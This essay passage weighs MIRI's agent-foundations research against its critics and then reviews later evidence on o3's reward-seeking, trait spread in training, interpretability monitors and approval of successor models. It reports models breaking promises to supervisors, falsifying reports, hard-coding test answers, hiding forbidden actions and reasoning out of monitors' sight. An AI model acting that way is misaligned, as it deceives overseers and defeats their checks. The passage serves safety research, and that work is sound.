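Dewey's second reason was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He considered whether this was only because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style. He believed something similar had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance. But the reviewers of MIRI's computer science papers had described the work thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, so he doubted that they had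 simply misunderstood it.

AI researchers had also shown much more interest in MIRI's other topics, value specification and corrigibility, than in HRAD. A limited system needs above all to obey its operators, so these researchers were taking up the part of MIRI's agenda closest to the plan for a task AGI.

### Learning to reason from people

Dewey's largest reason for lowering his estimate from 20 to 10 percent was that he expected more from training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. He also wanted the AI to recognize unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and check with people more often.

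Christiano had argued that such an AI would not need to copy human judgment perfectly. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want an AI to kill them. An AI that was roughly right would ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and its users could correct its remaining mistakes. This argument suits a task AGI well, since its operators are supposed to remain in control and answer its questions.

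One reader asked what would happen when the AI had to do better than people. Christiano answered that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds, and that this AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor. He hoped this would produce increasingly intelligent systems that still reasoned in ways people would endorse if they knew more. The plan avoids Löb's theorem, because nobody has to prove the next system trustworthy. But it requires a long line of successors, when the original system may never have needed to build one, and an error people miss could grow from one to the next. Another reader doubted that human reasoning would remain safe with so much more computing power, since people may be fairly safe only because they can't think very fast or remember very much.

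Dai thought it was too early to call Christiano's approach more promising, since far fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He also asked how an AI could keep up with less careful rivals if its overseers disapproved of the dangerous techniques those rivals used. He thought MIRI's plan had an advantage here because its AI could gain a decisive lead in a few important areas without being the best at everything. An AI built for a pivotal act would not have to be the best at everything either, however people built it. Christiano replied that he would prefer his systems to be competitive but that his approach did not strictly require it.

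### Early mistakes and obvious failures

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary of MIRI's case but changed the part about small mistakes. He worried about choices that look small early in the design process and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start, so if the zero is missing, a program can run past the end into other parts of memory. This has remained a major source of security flaws for decades because so much software depends on the original choice.

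He did not expect most serious flaws to lead directly to catastrophe. He thought the most likely result was that the system would not work, and another was that it would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. If a careful team's project failed, he thought the main reasons would be that the team could not build AGI, or that it could see its AGI was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

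The second of these would be especially serious for a project that planned a pivotal act, because others would soon be able to build dangerous AI too. A team that could recognize a bad system would still fail if it had to redesign the system from scratch. The risk of having to start over is a better reason to develop theory early than the fear that nobody would notice the flaws. But the theory has to address choices that designers will face, and Soares gave no example of an AI design choice that logical induction or decision theory would have improved.

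Soares also said that MIRI emphasized unknown dangers less than Dewey had, and often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. Dewey asked for examples. He had thought that failures were the wrong way to understand HRAD, and Soares's remarks on logical uncertainty had seemed to confirm this.

MIRI's answer included two ways a task AGI could fail. It could look for extreme solutions, such as using poisonous paint to turn cars pink. Or its goal could match what people intended while the system is weak, but stop matching as it becomes more capable. MIRI said that such predictions influenced all its research decisions. Dewey could reasonably have wanted more, since a funder has to choose between topics and MIRI did not explain in its answer why these topics would help most.

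Dewey expected that if HRAD was needed, an earlier, less dangerous system would probably fail in a way that showed it. He admitted that this might not happen, because a deceptive AI would have reason to behave well until it could get away with misbehaving. One reader thought the case for HRAD would be stronger if AI became powerful suddenly, because its builders would then have only one attempt, as MIRI expected, and would need to get the fundamentals right. Dewey answered that he preferred an AI that people could correct for exactly that situation. He feared that trying to solve everything formally beforehand would be riskier, because people would have to notice every important problem before they built anything.

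Dewey still thought somebody should do the work. Few others would do it if MIRI stopped, and he thought it would be wrong to put the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was as low as 1 percent. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether HRAD was more important than it seemed. One reader objected that if a topic had a 10 percent chance of being essential to survival, as many people as possible should work on it. Dewey had estimated only the chance that HRAD would significantly help, so that conclusion doesn't follow from his number.

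### What MIRI was supposed to be claiming

Dewey criticized complete axiomatic descriptions, but MIRI had not always claimed that it needed one. In 2020 Issa Rice, who has catalogued many debates in AI safety, separated three cases that people seemed to have in mind when they argued about HRAD:

- Deconfusion: researchers become less confused about subjects such as logical uncertainty, and this helps them design safe AI, even if they never arrive at an exact theory.
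- Precise specification: researchers find a theory exact enough to build at least one AI that they understand from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers find a theory that tells them roughly what any AI will do, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, added a fourth and weaker case, that work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) has some incidental value. They credited it to Dai, who had argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. The other three cases imply that HRAD is the most important research in AI safety and that without it people have no hope of aligning AI smarter than themselves.

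Critics and supporters disagreed partly because they were discussing different cases for the research. Rice and Manheim found that several people at MIRI had argued for deconfusion. Nobody there seemed to have argued for prediction, though Dewey could be read as arguing against it. Outside MIRI, they found one supporter of prediction, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave without following every particle.

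Dewey's objection that an exact theory might take too much computation to run applies much less to deconfusion. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over to real AI. He expected the benefit to come from stating problems clearly and from solutions whose central idea could be explained in about three paragraphs. A critic can still ask for an example of a clearer idea that has made a system safer, but the case for deconfusion doesn't depend on an engineer having run logical induction.

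The three cases roughly match different needs. Precise specification would meet a need of type (a), in which the system's builders use the theory as part of the design. Deconfusion would mostly meet a need of type (c), a better general understanding. Prediction would help with type (b) needs, since designers who could predict what a trained network would do could also check whether it had started planning about subjects they wanted it to avoid.

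Builders of a task AGI need far less than a theory that predicts the behavior of all possible agents, because they have to understand only their own system. To stop other people's AI by destroying the chips it runs on, they would not need to predict what that AI would have done. Precise specification therefore suits a limited system better than prediction does, if people can wait for it. If they can't, they need a way to examine the particular system they have trained. That is easier than developing a theory of all possible agents, but a theory of ideal agents may not provide it.

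Rice and Manheim also pointed out that all three strong cases depend on other approaches being unlikely to succeed. Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that MIRI believed aligning AI built by ordinary methods was probably infeasible. Dewey suspected that this belief was his main disagreement with MIRI, so they could have agreed about everything HRAD might achieve and still disagreed about whether people needed it.

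A reader of Rice's cases for HRAD thought they left out a more modest position. If mainstream AI researchers do most of what safety requires but leave a few problems unsolved, HRAD could be the best of those to start on early, even if it isn't enough by itself to build a safe AI. Soares and Fallenstein gave similar reasons in 2014 for choosing neglected problems. The modest position is easier to defend than the stronger cases, but a supporter still has to show that HRAD is among the problems mainstream researchers will leave unsolved.

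### Momentum or fitness

According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced that phrase in September 2018 for the belief that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can calculate an object's momentum from its mass and velocity. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, noting that human minds and neural networks are both messy, and he linked this suspicion to his doubts about agent foundations.

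Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this did not make him less interested in MIRI's work. Biologists, he said, want to understand evolution even though they cannot write an equation for the fitness of a horse. He compared people who saw no need for agent foundations to biologists who saw no need to know about evolution. He didn't believe there was one true rationality or decision theory to find. He worked on the subject because he was still confused about it, and thought safety research was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused.

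This led Ngo to restate his objection. He accepted that people might find a good theory of intelligence, but doubted that studying perfect reasoners would lead them to it. A biologist who tried to discover evolution by imagining animals that lived forever and had infinitely many children would probably not get far. Ngo thought researchers would do better to study how existing minds work, and he wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic.

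Demski agreed in part. He had started to move away from perfect rationality himself, but he did not think it fairly described logical induction, which is about reasoners with limited computing power. Ngo answered that starting with an ideal and making it more realistic will not work if the ideal makes no sense.

In this form, Ngo's objection is more serious for a task AGI than for a Sovereign. A Sovereign that keeps improving itself might come closer to an ideal reasoner over time, so people could learn something about what it will become by studying the ideal. The designers of a task AGI intend to stop well short of that ideal, with a system that is excellent at a few subjects, ignores most others and stops thinking when it has a good enough answer. Theories of perfect reasoning are least useful for understanding such a system.

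One mathematically minded reader defended general theory by comparing AI with aircraft. The knowledge engineers need depends on the risk, such as chemistry if the fuel might explode, or electricity and weather if lightning might strike. This reader thought the risk from AI came from a very general fact about optimization: the harder a system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want, the further the results can depart from what they want. If the danger is that general, people need a general theory to deal with it. But limiting how hard a system pursues its goal is one of the main purposes of a task AGI, so a practical limit that worked would also reduce the need for the theory.

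Ngo has since changed his mind and now endorses something very close to the view he criticized.

### From a theory to a working system

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that a rough theory of rationality might be possible. He doubted that anyone could use it to make real AI systems safer, because many steps separate the theory from those systems.

He explained this with computer programs. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python does not have to think about how the chip does it, because the answer is practically always right. Other programmers can build on that program without thinking about addition. People can create something as complicated as a search engine only because each layer beneath it is reliable. If the layers were often slightly wrong, programmers would have to keep every layer's exceptions in mind.

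Shah thought a rough theory could support conclusions about things directly related to it. For example, anyone who knows about natural selection can see why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. But he thought HRAD was at least two steps from a real AGI, since researchers would have to apply it to machine learning and then apply the result to the system. Each added step makes failure more likely. If three independent steps lead from a theory to a finished system and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works only about half the time. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, the chain works more than 99 percent of the time. Rice and Manheim quote Shah as expecting MIRI's theories always to be "relatively-imprecise". He said he had only weak confidence in all this.

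One reader answered that people have built successful companies, and even governments, on rough theories of management and liberty. Shah thought these companies and governments were only one step removed from the theories. The same reader noted that engineers can design for failure, so that a computer keeps working when some of its transistors break. To do this, they need to know roughly how often a part will fail, and nobody has such an estimate for a theory of rationality.

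Demski questioned whether safety needs an exact theory. People who protect computers from attack rarely have an exact model of the attacker. They try to show that a system is secure using very few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that people could not use a rough theory of rationality to work out which assumptions were safe to make.

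An argument based on a ban on running unchecked programs is the kind Demski wanted. It assumes that the checks work and that the AI cannot run anything else. Both assumptions are about the actual system, so designers can state them without a theory of rationality. A claim that the AI will never think about its operators is much harder to defend this way, because it depends on what happens inside a trained network.

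### Which systems the critics had in mind

Shah found it plausible that people would need to understand intelligence at the level of agent foundations to align AI much more powerful than themselves, though he found the opposite plausible too. He expected the first powerful systems to be only somewhat more capable than people. They could still threaten humanity's survival, but he thought researchers could make them safe by working directly on machine learning. People could then use those systems to help solve agent foundations before building anything much more powerful.

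So Shah thought the first system would not need the theory, because he expected it to have modest abilities, whatever its job. He saw HRAD as contingency research of type (d) for the first system and as perhaps necessary for later ones. He also thought MIRI might not finish in time. He argued that if people could not build powerful AI without the theory, they would lose little by leaving the theory until later, so he focused on cases where they could build powerful AI soon without it. MIRI worried about the same cases but drew the opposite conclusion.

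Dewey's main objections apply however limited or powerful the first system is. If people build AI from neural networks, and nobody can connect HRAD to neural networks, the theory will not help with either a task AGI or a Sovereign. He came closer than Shah to denying that the work was useful, but he still gave it a one in ten chance and wanted MIRI to continue. Open Philanthropy's advisers took a similar position, with more doubt that the work would help if deep learning produced AI soon. Dai went further in one respect. Rice and Manheim report that he gave up research on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI more than it made AI safer.

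None of these critics argued that a bounded job would let a system do without the theory. Cotton-Barratt came closest, suggesting that the first systems might plan only within certain domains. Shah's reason applies to a task AGI only if a system "somewhat more capable than people" could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought it could not, and he also thought Shah's next step, using early AI to do alignment research, was too dangerous for a first system. Shah and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that weak systems do not need agent foundations and still disagree about whether the first system able to perform a pivotal act does.

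## Capable systems built without the theory

MIRI and Shah both thought people might build powerful AI before anyone finished the theory, and people have now done so. Those systems are good evidence about whether a machine needs the theory to be capable, but weaker evidence about whether its builders need the theory to control it.

### How AlphaGo decides what to calculate

The rules of Go alone determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer can work this out. A Go program therefore has to choose each move within a time limit while uncertain about a logical fact.

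AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, uses two trained neural networks. One gives each possible move a probability of being the move a strong player would choose. The other estimates the chance of winning from a position. The program follows one line of play at a time until it reaches a position it has not examined, estimates the chance of winning there, and includes that estimate in the average for every move on the line. To decide which move to look at next, it gives each one a score, which in simplified form is:

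score = average chance of winning + p × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here p is the first network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the program has looked at that move, and N is the total number of times it has looked at any move in that position.

Suppose the program has looked at move A 80 times and move B 20 times. Move A has a p of 0.6 and an average of 55 percent, and move B has a p of 0.4 and an average of 48 percent. A scores about 0.62 and B scores 0.67, so the program looks at B next, even though B's average is lower. If B's average stays at 48 percent, the program returns to A after eight more looks at B. When its time is up, it plays the move it has looked at most often.

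The second part of the score comes from the mathematics of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. AlphaGo's programmers therefore did have some theory, but it treats each look as a random draw and doesn't address how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their program also directs limited computation toward one decision with a deadline, a problem that logical induction leaves open.

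The method can fail badly on an unusual move. Lee won one of the five games partly because of a move that AlphaGo had given a probability of about one in ten thousand. With a p that low, an unexamined move gets a bonus of only 0.1 in the simplified formula, even after the search has looked at other moves a million times. A logical inductor can also make a terrible prediction after years of good ones, so it would not obviously have prevented this mistake.

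### Proofs of open problems

Language models now have to handle logical uncertainty in mathematics, the subject for which MIRI developed its theory. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026), an article for the investment firm Amplify Partners, describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions or can break down. OpenAI started 10,000 AI agents on the problem on September 1, 2026, and they returned an answer 88 hours later, after the equivalent of about a century of continuous work by a single agent. For most of that time, the agents could not have known which approaches would succeed, but they still had to choose which ones to pursue.

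People disagree about how much the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point. Choosing a promising starting point takes judgment under logical uncertainty, so humans may have supplied some of that judgment. But nobody had to program a logical inductor into the agents, so the result is strong evidence against a need of type (a), in which a capable system must contain the theory as a component.

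A defender of the theory could answer, as Soares did about rules of thumb, that the trained networks probably approximate some ideal of good reasoning. Even if they do, their developers built them without first working out what that ideal is.

Mathematics is an unusually safe subject for this kind of reasoning. If an agent guesses wrong about how to prove something, it wastes some time, and a person or program can check the finished proof. Nobody can check a new nanomachine that way before switching it on. Success in mathematics is therefore much weaker evidence about how far to trust a system's judgment when there is no proof to check.

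It is also close to an AI that proves theorems people have chosen, which Yudkowsky gave as an example of something that is not pivotal. He expected the race to build dangerous AI to go on as before, and it has. No AI system has performed a pivotal act, so all the evidence about whether one could do it safely is indirect. Today's leading models are not task AGIs either. Their developers train them on almost every subject and sell them for almost every use, so nobody has found out how hard it is to limit a system with the necessary abilities to one job.

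### Good results for the wrong reason

MIRI claimed that opaque systems would work but would be hard to direct. In late 2021 Shah and Yudkowsky discussed Shah's summary of this argument. Shah agreed that powerful planning with a bad goal was dangerous, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that the goal would be good enough without much work on alignment. Yudkowsky wanted optimists to describe concrete cases. In his own case, an AI writes megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that place trillions of atoms, and no person could check what all the instructions are for.

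In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested what OpenAI's o3 had learned to aim for. The model was trained partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever an automated grader scored well. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users behaves exactly like one that cares only about the grader.

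A model can give the answer it expects a grader to reward instead of the one the user requested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and his coauthors, reports that a late version of o3, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 when a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

Such examples are not a reliable test, because capable models often recognize a statement about a grader as a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the models false beliefs by training them further on thousands of articles, memos and other documents written by a language model. One copy of o3 learned that the grader preferred a compact way of writing lists in Python, while OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the compact form 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap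 of 50 percentage points would measure how much more the model followed the grader than the leaders.

The documents had to put the two in conflict because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others agreed. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because its training had worked least well.

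They then examined four snapshots from one o3 training run that included no safety training, and retrained 36 copies of each. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early snapshot to the late one, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

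| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 points to 78. Under a grader that rewarded honesty, broken promises fell from 24 percent to 9, so a developer who tested only under that grader would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

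The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no effect. That test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. But Højmark and colleagues found a stronger leaning toward the grader in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

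Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI found that adding a small amount of training in good conduct to a model's ordinary training made the model more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current models seemed pretty well aligned to him. He thought the choice between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of an average person was close, and he would probably have picked Claude's. He was still very worried about future models.

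In Taylor's version of MIRI's argument, hidden planning would come with a more or less random goal. Training selects for pleasing the grader, so that goal is far from random, even though developers don't intend it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models often take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding a test's expected answers into a program. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent.

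A task AGI with this fault might do well on every job people could check, but on the megabytes of instructions Yudkowsky describes, it would aim for whatever its operators were likely to approve.

### Why training spreads a trait

If the builders of a task AGI knew which kinds of training produce a bad trait, they could avoid them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form:

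change in how common a trait is = covariance of score and trait ÷ average score

Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about the grader. Those attempts score 0.9 on average and the others score 0.6, so the overall average is 0.72. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its score, the share with such reasoning rises to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.72, or 50 percent.

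The reasoning need not have caused the higher scores. In one simulation, the score depended only on the quality of each action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common. The trait could not spread if no action had it at the start, because training had nothing to select.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Teun van der Weij and six coauthors tested the framework on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

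Varied training favors reasoning about reward over habits that work on only one kind of task. If 1,000 training attempts are split evenly among ten kinds of task, such a habit gets 100 chances to earn a reward. If they are split among 500 kinds, it gets two. Reasoning about what the grader will reward can succeed in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* also concludes from a toy model that enough variety in training can make this reasoning dominant, even if a model is very unlikely to use it at first.

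This seems to favor a task AGI, since a system with one job could be trained more narrowly. But a project might need varied training to produce a system that can invent new technology, and then the task AGI would lose that advantage.

Ngo once compared intelligence to evolutionary fitness and doubted that people would come to understand it by studying perfect reasoners. The new work is also theory, but it describes what training does to actual models, and developers can test it on them.

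### Looking inside the models

Developers would depend less on such predictions if they could see what a model was thinking about. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

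Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

The need for them is growing because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. His team studies what the models were "thinking" at the time to find out why.

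Partial methods can still be useful. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor described by Højmark and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal activity associated with the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

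These results bear on Yudkowsky's plan to limit what the system thinks about, because the operators would have to notice when it started thinking about a forbidden subject. Monitors of this kind might meet this type (b) need, but only if they rarely missed anything, since one missed episode could be enough for the system to work out a dangerous plan. Operators who relied on a system's notes to limit what it remembered from one day to the next would have a similar problem if it did much of its reasoning without writing it down.

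### Whether the theory would have prevented these failures

In one test, the late o3 snapshot broke its promise even though its written reasoning mentioned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Logical induction would not have helped, because the model was not missing a good probability for a mathematical statement. Tiling agents would not have helped either, because it was not deciding whether to trust a successor, nor would a better decision theory, because no copy or predictor was involved.

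The failure is much closer to the one in MIRI's diamond example, where a program changes its own score instead of doing its job. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a model that seeks reward might try to take over the process that rewards it. MIRI understood this danger before anyone trained o3. But it never found a way to give a trained system a goal about the world, so developers could not have used its results to fix the model.

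MIRI's plan to replace gradient descent might have done more if it had succeeded.

Related conceptual work was more useful. Højmark and his coauthors distinguish between a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for example by behaving well so that nobody retrains it. One of their sources for this distinction is a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four coauthors, including MIRI's Garrabrant. That paper was about trained systems that contain planners with goals of their own, which is close to Taylor's worry about subsystems. It helped later researchers decide what to look for, a benefit of type (c), though it did so by analyzing what training might produce and did not depend on a solution to any of the four problems in highly reliable agent design.

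### Scaling before self-improvement

MIRI had assumed, in its work on successors, that self-improvement would be central to powerful AI. In their second conversation in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what the success of deep learning meant for that assumption. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI could advance, and had stressed recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes an AI better at making the next. He now thought he had concentrated on an interesting route to rapid progress and missed a more boring one, in which developers use 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and get results.

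He did not think this refuted his arguments about self-improvement, which concerned how an already advanced AI could go far beyond human ability, not how AI would first become advanced. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI that escaped control to improve itself very rapidly. Ngo drew a stronger lesson, arguing that if somebody had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding the risk.

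For a task AGI, whether the necessary ability comes before self-improvement matters more than whether Yudkowsky was right about self-improvement. If people can reach that ability by training larger models, the first system can do its job without ever rewriting itself. Research on self-improvement then becomes contingency research of type (d), needed if the project loses control of the system or continues past the first job.

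### Who approves the next model

AI models have nevertheless begun to help build their successors. They now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. They also help people study other models. In the work on o3, a language model wrote the documents that gave the snapshots false beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how close AI is to building its successors on its own, the subject of a September discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

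Dario Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 and now runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait alone would limit a company to four to six such steps a year, which is much closer to the "tens" of changes that Christiano expected than to the billion that had made proof seem necessary.

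The Löbian obstacle does not return in this arrangement, because a company's staff can rely on experiments, outside opinions and experience with earlier models instead of formal proof. But they still face the general problem of Vingean reflection.

Their tests may not be enough to solve it. Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to care about its users or only about its grader. If both kinds of model would pass the safety test 95 percent of the time, a pass would not change those odds, and neither would another sixty days of similar tests. The delay helps only if the company uses it to run tests on which the two kinds would behave differently, such as the experiments with false beliefs.

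A model's goals can also change without anyone approving a successor. The o3 snapshots came from a single training run, and the grader's influence grew between them through many small adjustments that nobody judged individually. A model in training usually doesn't decide whether to accept each change, as MIRI's tiling agents do. Waiting between models would not catch this kind of change by itself, which is why Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models during training as well as after release.

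Trusting the new model becomes harder if the current model also helps check it. A checker that seeks reward will try to produce reports that score well. Those reports might be very good if its training rewarded it for finding real faults, but it might leave out the most important fault if it learned that people prefer reassuring reports. The staff would then have to decide whether to believe one AI about another, and a proof that the current model trusts the new one would be little help if they did not trust the current one.

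A project with a single job can limit how often it makes this decision, because it can stop once it has a model that can do the job. But if earlier models wrote much of that model's code and many of its tests, the project already relies on their work when it decides whether to switch on the task AGI.
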